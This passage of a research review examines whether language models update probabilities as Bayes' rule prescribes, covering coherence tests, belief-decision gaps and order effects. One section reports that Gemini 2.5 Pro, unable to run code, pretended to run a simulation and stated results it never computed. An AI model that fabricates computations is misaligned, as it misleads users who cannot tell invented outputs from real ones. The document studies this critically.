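The reference answer for 20 Questions comes from the model itself, because no outside authority can say how likely a "yes" to "Does it swim?" is for every animal. The researchers ask the model how probable each reply is for each animal, multiply the probabilities for each animal, and rescale the products to sum to 1. They then compare the results with the model's judgment of how well each animal fits all the replies together. For example, if a model gives each of five replies a probability of 90% for an otter and 99% for a beaver, the products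 are 0.59 and 0.95. With no other candidates, the otter should then get 38% and the beaver 62%. The test checks only whether the model's judgments agree with each other, so a model with inaccurate beliefs about otters could still pass.

ProteinWorld consists of five invented worlds, each with eight protein classes and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior and every distribution, so the exact posterior can be calculated and compared with the model's answer. In the example from the first section, the measurement was −1.466. One class has a mean of −0.784 and a variance of 0.430, so its normal density at that point is 0.354. Another has a mean of 0.943 and a variance of 0.808, so its density is 0.012. The remaining two densities are practically zero. With equal priors, the posterior for the first class is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967.

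Filbry and colleagues measured the KL divergence of each model's beliefs from the reference after every step. They also ran a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments, and compared the probability it gave the true answer with the model's. Without reasoning, all five models diverged from the reference after a few steps, and by the end they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the program did in both games. Qwen2.5 32B and Phi-4, the oldest of the five, have no reasoning mode. The other three, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 35B, had theirs switched off.

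With reasoning on, those three models had a KL divergence close to zero in ProteinWorld regardless of how many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The models set up the calculation correctly, and their few errors came from arithmetic slips or from running out of tokens before the last step. They often used thousands of tokens rechecking a posterior that was already right.

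In 20 Questions, reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the researchers read token probabilities from the models without reasoning and asked the reasoning models to write a number, so the difference in method may account for some of the improvement. In ProteinWorld, models wrote out a distribution both with and without reasoning, so that comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning.

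### When the posterior has no formula

The hard version of ProteinWorld cannot be solved by hand. The probability of a measurement is an average over all possible values of a protein's hidden attributes, which depend on one another in nonlinear ways. This average has no closed form, so the usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random values of the attributes for each class and averages the resulting probabilities.

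Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without help. When it could not run code, it wrote as if it were running the simulation and reported results it had never computed. Filbry and colleagues then told it not to simulate, and it estimated the answer from the average attributes of each class. Finally, they let it run Python. The table shows its answers after two experiments with four classes.

| Class | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code |
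|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The invented simulation put 85% on a class with a reference probability of 26%, giving a KL divergence of 1.07. The answer without simulation looks less extreme but has a higher divergence, about 4.9, because it rules out two classes with a combined probability of 42%. With code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation that drew a million values per class, and the divergence was almost zero. Small differences are unavoidable because the reference is also a simulation. Across all the runs, Gemini with code performed as well as the Bayesian program.

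The invented output is the most worrying of these results, because a user who saw only the final probabilities could not tell them from real ones. Not every model invented output, however. Gemma 4 31B identified that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation.

### Why the studies disagree

According to Gupta and colleagues, language models update their beliefs broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Qiu and colleagues find that the models fall far short of that standard, and Filbry and colleagues find both results, depending on the setting. The studies differ in which models they tested, whether those models could write out intermediate steps, and what counted as the answer.

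| Study | Models | Intermediate steps | Answer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Open, up to 12B | No | Next-word probability | Right direction, short memory |
| Samanta and colleagues | Open, 3B–70B, 2024 | No | Probability of an answer letter | Small models too cautious, large ones too extreme |
| Qiu and colleagues | Up to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini | Mostly no | Chosen flight | Little learning after round 1 |
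| Mu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to o1 | Yes | Chosen cage or stated probability | From below human level to nearly perfect |
| Guiomar and colleagues | Up to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Little or extended | Chosen button | Reasoning greatly improves interpretation |
| Filbry and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B to Gemma 4 31B | Off and on | Mostly written distributions | Poor when off, nearly exact when on |
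| Li and colleagues | Open, 8B–397B | With and without written counts | Next-word probability and written estimate | Correct weight only with written counts |

Intermediate steps explain the largest differences. The last three studies in the table compared the same models with and without these steps, or with more and fewer of them, so model age cannot explain the gains. A newer model is also not enough by itself, since Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, still gave poor posteriors with reasoning off. In Mu and colleagues' results, by contrast, the newer models also reason better, so the two effects cannot be separated.

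The more likely explanation for the disagreement over coin flips is how the models were asked. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Samanta and colleagues allowed reasoning, and both tested an 8B Llama 3 model. But Gupta and colleagues asked the models to continue a sentence, while Samanta and colleagues asked them to pick an answer, which rewards choosing the more likely side.

The flight experiment remains a partial exception, since step-by-step prompting did not help Gemma 2 9B. That model is much older and has no reasoning mode. The task is also harder to do in writing than the simple version of ProteinWorld, because the assistant has to weigh hundreds of possible travellers without a stated formula for how they choose. Code might help here, as it did with the hard version of ProteinWorld. Qiu and colleagues did not test a reasoning model and leave open whether one would do better.

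Almost none of this work includes the strongest models of late 2026. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) is a partial exception. It gave models up to 16 short pieces of real scientific evidence about a hypothesis. On average, the evidence multiplied Qwen3's odds on the correct answer by 2.7 with its reasoning mode off, and Claude Opus 5's by only 1.4, the smallest factor of any model tested. Starting from 50%, Qwen3 would reach 73% and Opus 58%. Opus may have been too cautious, or Qwen3 may have read too much into weak findings that happened to point the right way. Real evidence of this kind has no exact posterior to compare against, so the size of the update doesn't show which model was closer to the Bayesian answer.

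## Updates and decisions compared with the model's own stated beliefs

Researchers can check a model's updates against its own stated beliefs even when they have no exact posterior to compare with. They ask for its prior, likelihoods and posterior in separate queries, then check whether the stated posterior matches the one Bayes' rule gives from the stated prior and likelihoods, as Filbry and colleagues did in 20 Questions. A similar check compares the probability a model states with the decision it makes.

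### One update in odds form

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) takes all three quantities from the probabilities that models give to pieces of text. In one of its ten categories, a speaker names a favourite author and mentions liking "social observers". The following numbers are invented to show how the test works.

- **Prior.** After "My favourite author is", the model gives "William Shakespeare" 6% and "Jane Austen" 3%. The odds are 2 to 1 for Shakespeare.
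- **Likelihoods.** After "I prefer reading", it gives "social observers" 0.01% if the speaker has just named Shakespeare and 0.04% if the speaker has named Austen. The ratio is 1 to 4.
- **Posterior.** If the speaker mentions social observers first, the model gives each author 4%. The odds are 1 to 1.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds should be 2/1 × 1/4 = 1/2. The expected change in log-odds is log(1/4), or −1.39, but the observed change is log(1) − log(2), or −0.69. The model updated in the right direction, but only half as far as its own likelihoods imply. Odds are convenient here because the list of possible authors is open-ended, and comparing two authors doesn't require probabilities for the rest.

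Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed changes. They also fitted a line to the changes. Its gradient would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian and is 0.5 in the example.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
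| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Falcon 3 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, except between the two largest GPT-2 models, where it fell. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91. All the models updated too little. With a gradient of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 3.

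The BCC cannot detect this shortfall, because a model whose updates were all exactly half the required size would score a perfect 1. The choice of measure may also explain a conflict with Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier measure, which was based on the size of errors, penalised models for more confident predictions.

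The low gradients may come from noise rather than from models discounting evidence. The probability of a phrase depends on its style as well as its meaning, which adds noise to the expected changes, and noise in the horizontal-axis variable flattens a fitted line. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they found that the gradient was lower for less likely phrases. They tested only models without instruction training or a reasoning mode, so the trend they found may not extend to current assistants.

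Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked two instruction-trained models for the numbers directly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. (The "hypocrisy" is that the models, like people in an earlier study, condemned a person who made the same kind of judgment.)

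The posteriors nearly matched Bayes' rule, but this was an easy test. In at least 99% of trials, the models gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. Under that estimate, a person who performs surgery must be the doctor, whatever the prior was.

The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. Claude put the posterior at 100% in all 210 conversations that asked for the likelihoods first. When the likelihoods came last, its median posterior was 95%, which conflicts with the 0% likelihood it then gave for nurses. As with the election forecasts, numbers already in a conversation can make later ones more coherent.

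Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in the first version of *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, whose title then began *Incoherent Beliefs*. They elicited priors, likelihoods and posteriors in a diabetes test, and the updated beliefs were often worse than the priors. This finding carries less weight than the others in the paper because the revised version's three main experiments are all about actions. It also doesn't contradict the rising BCC, since a model can update in line with its own likelihoods and still become less accurate if those likelihoods are wrong.

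### The information processing gap

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as an information processing rule, which turns a prior and evidence into a posterior. They call the model's deviation from the Bayesian update the information processing gap.

The idea goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner, who showed in 1988 that Bayes' rule follows from a requirement that an update lose no information. Let π(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, f(x|h) the likelihood of the evidence x, and q(h) the posterior that the model states. Zellner counts log π(h) + log f(x|h) as input and log q(h) + log m(x) as output, where m(x) is the total probability of the evidence. The average difference under q is

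$$\sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)\,m(x)}{\pi(h)\,f(x\mid h)}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where p is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the same prior and likelihoods. This is the KL divergence from the first section with the model's answer put first, so only the Bayesian posterior loses nothing. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) cautions that this result depends on how Zellner chose to measure information, so another measure could favour a different rule.

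Chen and colleagues tried several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

Breaking Bayes' rule can help a model reach the correct answer when its stated beliefs are wrong. Suppose a minister has a 50% chance of resigning, and two newspapers report that she will. Each report is four times as likely to appear if she is going to resign as if she is not. A model that treats the reports as independent should multiply the odds by 16 and answer 94%. But if the second newspaper always copies the first, its report adds no information, and the correct answer is 80%. A model that also treats the reports as independent, but halves every change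 in log-odds, would multiply the odds by 4 and answer 80%. Its information processing gap is 0.11, compared with 0 for the model that wrongly answers 94%.

*Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) explains how Bayesian inference can fail when its assumptions are badly wrong, and discusses a remedy called SafeBayes, which gives the data less weight. The cautious model did the same when it halved its updates.

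Applying the rules of probability to a model's stated numbers therefore does not guarantee a better answer, as Potash's decompositions also showed. But a large gap between the stated posterior and the one computed from the stated prior and likelihoods does show that these numbers cannot all be right.

### Predictable changes of mind

Another test, which needs no likelihoods, is whether a forecaster expects a probability to stay the same, on average, after new evidence. By the law of total probability, the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely they are, average to the prior. The forecaster may be able to predict the size of the next update, but if they expect tomorrow's evidence to raise the probability on average, they should raise it today.

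Suppose a hypothesis has a 20% probability of being true, and a weak test comes out positive 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The test then has a 44% chance of coming out positive. The table compares a Bayesian with someone who overreacts by counting every result twice.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result | Average | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
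|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 27.3% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| Over-reactor | 36.0% | 10.0% | 21.4% | 0.0169 | 0.0082 |

Movement is the average squared change in the probability p. Uncertainty reduction is the average fall in p(1 − p), a quantity that is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The two are equal for a Bayesian, but the over-reactor's movement exceeds its uncertainty reduction. The over-reactor's average probability also rises from 20%, and by symmetry it would fall from 80%. Plotting updates against earlier beliefs therefore gives a line with a negative slope for the over-reactor and a positive slope for a forecaster who gives the prior too much weight.

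Akke, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) applied both measures to five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. The models chose batches of experiments to find, for example, the best protein variant or reaction conditions, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. Another language model read each reasoning trace and estimated the probability that the tested model gave to each option being part of the best candidate. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the model chose, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

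Measurement error can make a rational forecaster seem to overreact. If a belief of 20% is recorded as 25%, the next accurate reading looks like a fall. High readings therefore tend to precede falls, and low readings tend to precede rises. Akke and colleagues found this bias in earlier versions of both measures and corrected for it.

After the correction, every model still over-reacted on every dataset analysed, whether the prompt used real chemical names, generic names with chemical descriptions, or no chemical information. The models changed their beliefs most after the first results. In contrast, He and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models drifted back towards their priors as they reasoned in forecasting and reviews of academic papers. Those models had rich background knowledge but received no new data, which may explain the difference.

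A bad prior could also produce some of this pattern. The averages in the table assume that hypotheses given 20% are true 20% of the time. If a model starts out overconfident, correct updating will tend to pull its beliefs towards the middle, which also gives a negative slope. The large first movement fits this explanation as well as it fits over-reaction.

The models' choices of experiment did not match their stated intentions. In their reasoning traces, the models mentioned exploring new options 92% of the time, but their choices were no rarer or more novel when they expressed a stronger intention to explore. They mostly picked candidates close to those already in the prompt. Akke and colleagues think the models sincerely tried to explore but lacked the skill. A statistical tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty helped only partly.

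### Splitting the cost of a bad decision

A model can make a bad decision because its probability is wrong or because it fails to act on the right one. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by asking for a probability and a decision in different conversations, using problems with a known correct probability and stated costs.

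Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 4 and a missed case a loss of 6. If the probability of a case is p, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) for raising the alarm and 6p for staying silent. Raising the alarm has the lower expected loss when p is above 4/(4 + 6), so the action threshold is 0.4.

Now let the true probability be 0.3 and the model's reported probability 0.45. The true expected cost is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for the alarm and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for silence, so silence is the right choice. But the reported 0.45 is above the threshold and implies raising the alarm. Regret is the expected cost of a choice minus the expected cost of the best one. Sun and colleagues split it as follows:

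$$\underbrace{L(\hat a)-L(a^*)}_{\text{total regret}}=\underbrace{L(a^{\hat p})-L(a^*)}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{L(\hat a)-L(a^{\hat p})}_{\text{optimisation residual}}.$$

L is the expected cost under the true probability, a* is the best action, $a^{\hat p}$ is the action that the reported probability implies, and â is the action the model chooses. The table also includes a case in which the model reports 0.35.

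| Reported probability | Model's choice | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Alarm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | Silence | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.35 | Alarm | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the model makes the right choice even though its stated belief implies the wrong one. It may have decided using a different probability from the one it reported. In the third row, the stated belief of 0.35 is also inaccurate, but there is no belief loss because the error does not move it across the threshold.

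Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked about a new case. Each model made decisions at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning made no errors that increased regret at any threshold, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning. The next table shows regret with five features, as a percentage of the largest possible regret.

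| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none | 5.7 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | medium | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | minimal | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | high | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
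| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | none | 9.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

For the OpenAI models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reasoning removed most of the optimisation residual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well without reasoning. With reasoning, the models' remaining loss was mostly belief loss, which in two cases was twice as large as without reasoning.

Worse reasoning probably explains little of that increase. In the benchmark, the true probability depends only on how many features are present, so the best estimate pools all cases with the same number. The prompt does not include this rule, so a careful reader might instead count only the cases that match the new one exactly, and a table of 300 may contain as few as about five of those.

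Sun and colleagues rescored the answers against the share of positive outcomes among exact matches. GPT-5.4 Mini's belief loss fell from 2.9 to 1.1 with reasoning but rose from 1.4 to 3.4 without it. The model was apparently counting exact matches when it reasoned, while its rougher estimate without reasoning happened to be closer to the pooled rate. As in the newspaper example, the careful calculation originally scored worse because it rested on the wrong assumption.

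To find out why GPT-5.5's decisions sometimes conflicted with its beliefs, Sun and colleagues also gave the model the probability it had reported, without the data, and asked only for a decision. The percentages show how often the decision matched the reported belief.

| Reasoning | Separate conversations | Same conversation | Probability supplied, no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.0% | 89.9% | 87.7% |
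| medium | 98.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 applied the costs perfectly once it had a probability in front of it. Its few mismatches across separate conversations therefore probably arose because it arrived at a slightly different probability when deciding. Without reasoning, supplying the probability barely helped, so the model seems to have had trouble weighing the costs. (Sun and colleagues also trained small models to improve their beliefs or decisions, which a later section covers.)

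### Bets against stated beliefs

In the current version of their paper, Pal and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bet on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They first elicited each model's probability, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

To check that the models understood the task, they used a fair coin that the market gave a 25% chance of heads. A bettor who wants the highest expected winnings should stake the whole $100 on heads. A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and so avoids ruin, should stake (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) of the $100, or $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models found the exact amounts.

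On the real questions, each model bet on the side implied by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the amounts their beliefs implied than a bet of zero would have been.

Sensibly learning from the market price cannot explain bets on the wrong side. If a model's estimate is 80% and the market price is 60%, any compromise between them is still above 60%, so the model should still bet on "yes", only with less money. Random error is not a good explanation either, because it would not push agreement below half, and the models chose the same side about 90% of the time under both betting goals. Models may tend to bet on the likelier outcome rather than the underpriced one. If a model's estimate is 80% and the market price is 90%, it should bet on "no", even though its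 estimate makes the event likely.

Pal and colleagues found milder mismatches between confidence and behaviour in other tasks. Models were only somewhat more likely to use a search tool when their confidence was low, and only somewhat more willing to defend an answer against a user's challenge when their confidence was high. Good calibration did not predict consistent behaviour (average correlation 0.17). None of the models was newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

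Other work has found similar gaps between models' beliefs and their decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often had useful confidence estimates but kept answering when the penalty for errors was high enough that they should have declined. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in strategic games often failed to choose the action with the highest payoff under their own beliefs, partly because they favoured certain answer letters.

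### A test that leaves preferences open

Most of these tests assume that the model accepts the payoffs in the prompt. A doctor who orders a scan at a 5% risk of cancer is very averse to missing a case, not inconsistent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces two conditions that a stated probability must meet whatever the model's preferences are.

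The first is that the stated probability must reflect all the information the model has about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and orders further tests for half of them. If 40% of the tested patients turn out to be ill but only 20% of the others, the model's choice of whom to test reflected information that its stated probability left out.

Under the second condition, a higher stated probability must shift the model's choices towards actions that are more valuable if the disease is present. Without this condition, a model that picked its probabilities and actions at random would pass.

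Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to diagnosis tasks in four medical settings, asking for probabilities and actions in separate conversations. The models' actions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Some of it may come from rounding. If a model reports both 28% and 32% as "30%", its actions can still reflect the difference, even if it has no other, hidden belief.

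### Whether a stated number is a belief

Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with desires and rationality, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder start from this view without settling whether it is correct. They find that models' written probabilities are relatively good measures of the beliefs that explain their choices, especially for the most capable models.

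This makes belief a matter of degree, and Sun and colleagues' nine thresholds can measure that degree. Someone acting on a single probability should switch from acting to not acting only once as the threshold rises. With five features, GPT-5.5 did so in every case at medium reasoning and in 84% of cases without reasoning, while Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in 45%. In the remaining cases, no single probability fits all nine choices, so no elicitation method could have found one.

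Pal and colleagues suggest that the mismatches they found may come in part from elicitation methods that miss the confidence guiding a model's actions, or from the model having no fixed confidence and forming a new one for each task. GPT-5.5's results with reasoning fit the second explanation, since its few mismatches nearly vanished once it could see the probability it had already given. Its stated probability was a good guide to its decisions even if it formed a new one each time.

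## Explanations from theory and from inside the model

A model that works out a new probability for every question could contradict itself for several reasons. Its answer may depend on details of the prompt's wording that carry no information. It may behave like a person who bases each judgment on a few imagined cases. It may represent one estimate internally and output another. Or it may repeat numbers that followed similar text in its training data. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model, but they predict different patterns of error, so some measurements can distinguish them.

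### Order and invented evidence

A language model predicts the next word from all the words before it, in their order. In many statistical problems, however, order carries no information. Observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, as with flips of one coin. Two heads and a tail should therefore lead to the same estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads, whatever their order. With a uniform prior on the coin's probability of heads, that estimate is (1 + 2)/(2 + 3), or 60%. A model that answers 70% when the tail came first and 50% when it came last violates exchangeability.

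The martingale property requires the expected future belief to equal the present one. The previous section applied this rule to new evidence from the world, but it also holds when the forecaster makes up the evidence. In the earlier example of 7 heads in 10 flips, the estimate was 8/12, or 2/3. Now let the forecaster invent an eleventh flip using that probability. Heads would raise the estimate to 9/13 and tails would lower it to 8/13, and the average is

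$$\frac23\times\frac{9}{13}+\frac13\times\frac{8}{13}=\frac{26}{39}=\frac23.$$

An invented flip contains no news, so it should not move the estimate on average.

Exchangeable predictions always have the martingale property, but predictions with the martingale property are not always exchangeable. For example, a forecaster might always set its new estimate of the chance of heads to 90% of the old one, plus 10 points if the latest flip was heads. From 70%, the estimate moves to 73% or 63%, which average 70% when weighted by their probabilities. But from 50%, heads followed by tails leads to 49.5%, while tails followed by heads leads to 50.5%. The models that Gupta and colleagues described, which discount older evidence, resemble this forecaster, so they could pass a martingale test and still give predictions that wrongly depend on order.

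De Finetti's theorem makes these properties a test of Bayesian inference. Under mild conditions, predictions for an infinite sequence are exchangeable if and only if they match those of a Bayesian who has some prior and treats the observations as independent draws from one unknown distribution. Predictions that fail a martingale test therefore cannot come from such a Bayesian, whatever the prior.

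Falck, Wang and Holmes ran this test on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They showed a model 50 coin flips, had it continue the sequence many times, and checked whether its later flips had the same average as its earlier ones. Continuations of 25 flips mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, though GPT-4's did not for two of the three coins. Continuations of 100 flips drifted more often. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models are not Bayesian, and warn that a drug company using such a model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial could get a result that depends on the order in which the model generated the patients.

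The drift in long continuations is weaker evidence than it looks. Falck and colleagues point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model lapses on 1% of flips, a continuation of 100 flips has a 63% chance of containing at least one lapse. Writing random flips is also a different skill from estimating a probability. Pournemat and colleagues found signs that models balance their lists as they write. One of the two martingale checks measures how successive flips correlate, so that habit alone could make a model fail it.

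### The price of one ordering

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, revised in 2026, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask how much the violations cost. They measure cost by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. When the Bayesian prediction b is the correct one, a model's expected extra log loss is the KL divergence of its prediction from b. Let $q_g$ be the model's prediction when it sees the observations in order g, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

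$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,$$

where J is never negative. It is the price of using one ordering instead of the average.

Suppose the model that answers 70% or 50%, depending on where the tail came, sees the two cases equally often. Its average answer is 60%, which matches the Bayesian answer, so the first term on the right is zero. Its extra log loss is 0.033 bits when it answers 70% and 0.029 bits when it answers 50%, so J is the average of the two, about 0.031 bits. For comparison, the Bayesian answer has an expected log loss of 0.97 bits on the flip.

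After 256 observations from a coin-like process, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5 14B. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the 7B model's predictions over orderings, the result diverged from the Bayesian answer by only about 0.002 bits, so most of the extra loss came from relying on one order. (They computed this divergence with the two distributions swapped, which makes little difference for numbers this small.) With few observations, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed share of each outcome, which gives 0% to any outcome not yet seen.

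The order effect seems to come largely from positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text. Restarting the position count for every example cut the variance between orderings by a factor of 21 in Qwen2.5 7B, though its predictions became slightly worse. In a control task where the first example did matter, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Chlon and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, and those without positional encoding showed no order effect. This was guaranteed because the networks combined their inputs in a way that ignores order unless an encoding supplies it.

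Falck et al. and Chlon et al. can both be right, because log loss penalizes moderate errors only slightly. Answering 58% when the correct answer is 50% adds only 0.020 bits of loss, but errors of that size are enough to fail many of the coherence checks in earlier sections. "Bayesian in expectation" therefore fairly describes how well these two models predict coin flips, but a user who asks once may still get an incoherent answer.

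### Drift that fades

The martingale test can also use ordinary questions. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation, with its earlier answers visible. If each answer came from a stable belief, the average probability of each option would be the same at every step. These averages shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list of earlier answers with five drawn in separate conversations removed much of the early drift. Tests on OLMo 3 7B gave similar results.

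Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief but cannot reach it immediately, though their own accuracy figures count against this. On a test of common sense, Llama got 78% right when asked directly. The distribution it settled into got only 50% right without the five starting answers, and 78% with them. A distribution so much less accurate than the model's direct answers is unlikely to be what it believed all along.

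Copying would also produce stability. A forecaster that gives each option the share it has had so far satisfies the martingale property. After 7 A's in 10 answers, it gives A 70%, and the next answer moves this to 8/11 or 7/11, which still average 70% when weighted by their probabilities. It stays near whatever mix it started with. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

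Averaging over different wordings largely removes the contradictions in some models, as we would expect if sensitivity to the exact text were the only cause and its effects cancelled out. But Potash found that contradictions in Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 remained after averaging over three wordings, so something must also push these models' answers in a consistent direction.

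### Judgments from a few imagined cases

Zhu and Griffiths propose a source for such a push. They borrow the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of how people judge probabilities. Asked how likely rain is on a random day, a person imagines N days and counts the x that are rainy. Because a few imagined days prove little, the person combines the count with a prior worth β rainy days and β dry ones. If θ is the underlying probability of rain, the judgment and its average are

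$$\hat p=\frac{x+\beta}{N+2\beta},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat p]=\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With β = 1, this is the formula for the coin with a uniform prior, except that the flips are imaginary.

Suppose θ is 40% and the person imagines only two days. The probability that neither day is rainy is 36%, that exactly one is rainy is 48%, and that both are rainy is 16%. The person's judgments in these three cases are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the average judgment is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.75 = 45%. With 18 imagined days, the average is 41%, the same as for the forecaster in the section on coherence checks, who moved every number a tenth of the way towards 50%.

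The prior adds β/(N + 2β) to every judgment, which is 5 percentage points with 18 days. Each extra positive term in an identity therefore leaves a surplus of 5 points, which matches the pattern in the models' answers.

The theory also predicts how much repeated judgments vary:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{N\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}.$$

With 18 imagined days, the standard deviation is 10.6 points when θ is 50% and 3.0 points when θ is 2%. A plot of variance against the average judgment is therefore an inverted U, as it was for the models. Larger models had smaller deviations from zero and less variable answers, and a larger N would explain both.

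The results also fit a rival account of human judgment, which has no prior but assumes that people sometimes misread their samples. If they misread one in twenty, a true 40% becomes 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 41%, the same as before. Zhu and Griffiths say that their data do not distinguish the two accounts. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because de Finetti's theorem lets them treat next-word prediction as implicit Bayesian inference. But the theorem requires exchangeability, which Falck and colleagues later found that models violate, and Zhu and Griffiths note that the assumption may not hold for individual tokens. The imagined cases also cannot be literal, because a model normally calculates next-word probabilities without randomness, which enters only when a word is drawn from them.

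Other results fit the theory less well:

- The pull towards 50% raises one member of a complementary pair by as much as it lowers the other, so the two should still total 100% on average. In Freedman and Toni's test, GPT-4o's totals mostly missed 100% by more than 10 points even after averaging.
- The pull never reverses the order of two probabilities. Only chance could make a narrower event look more probable than a broader one, as in Gemini's forecasts for the Donbass.
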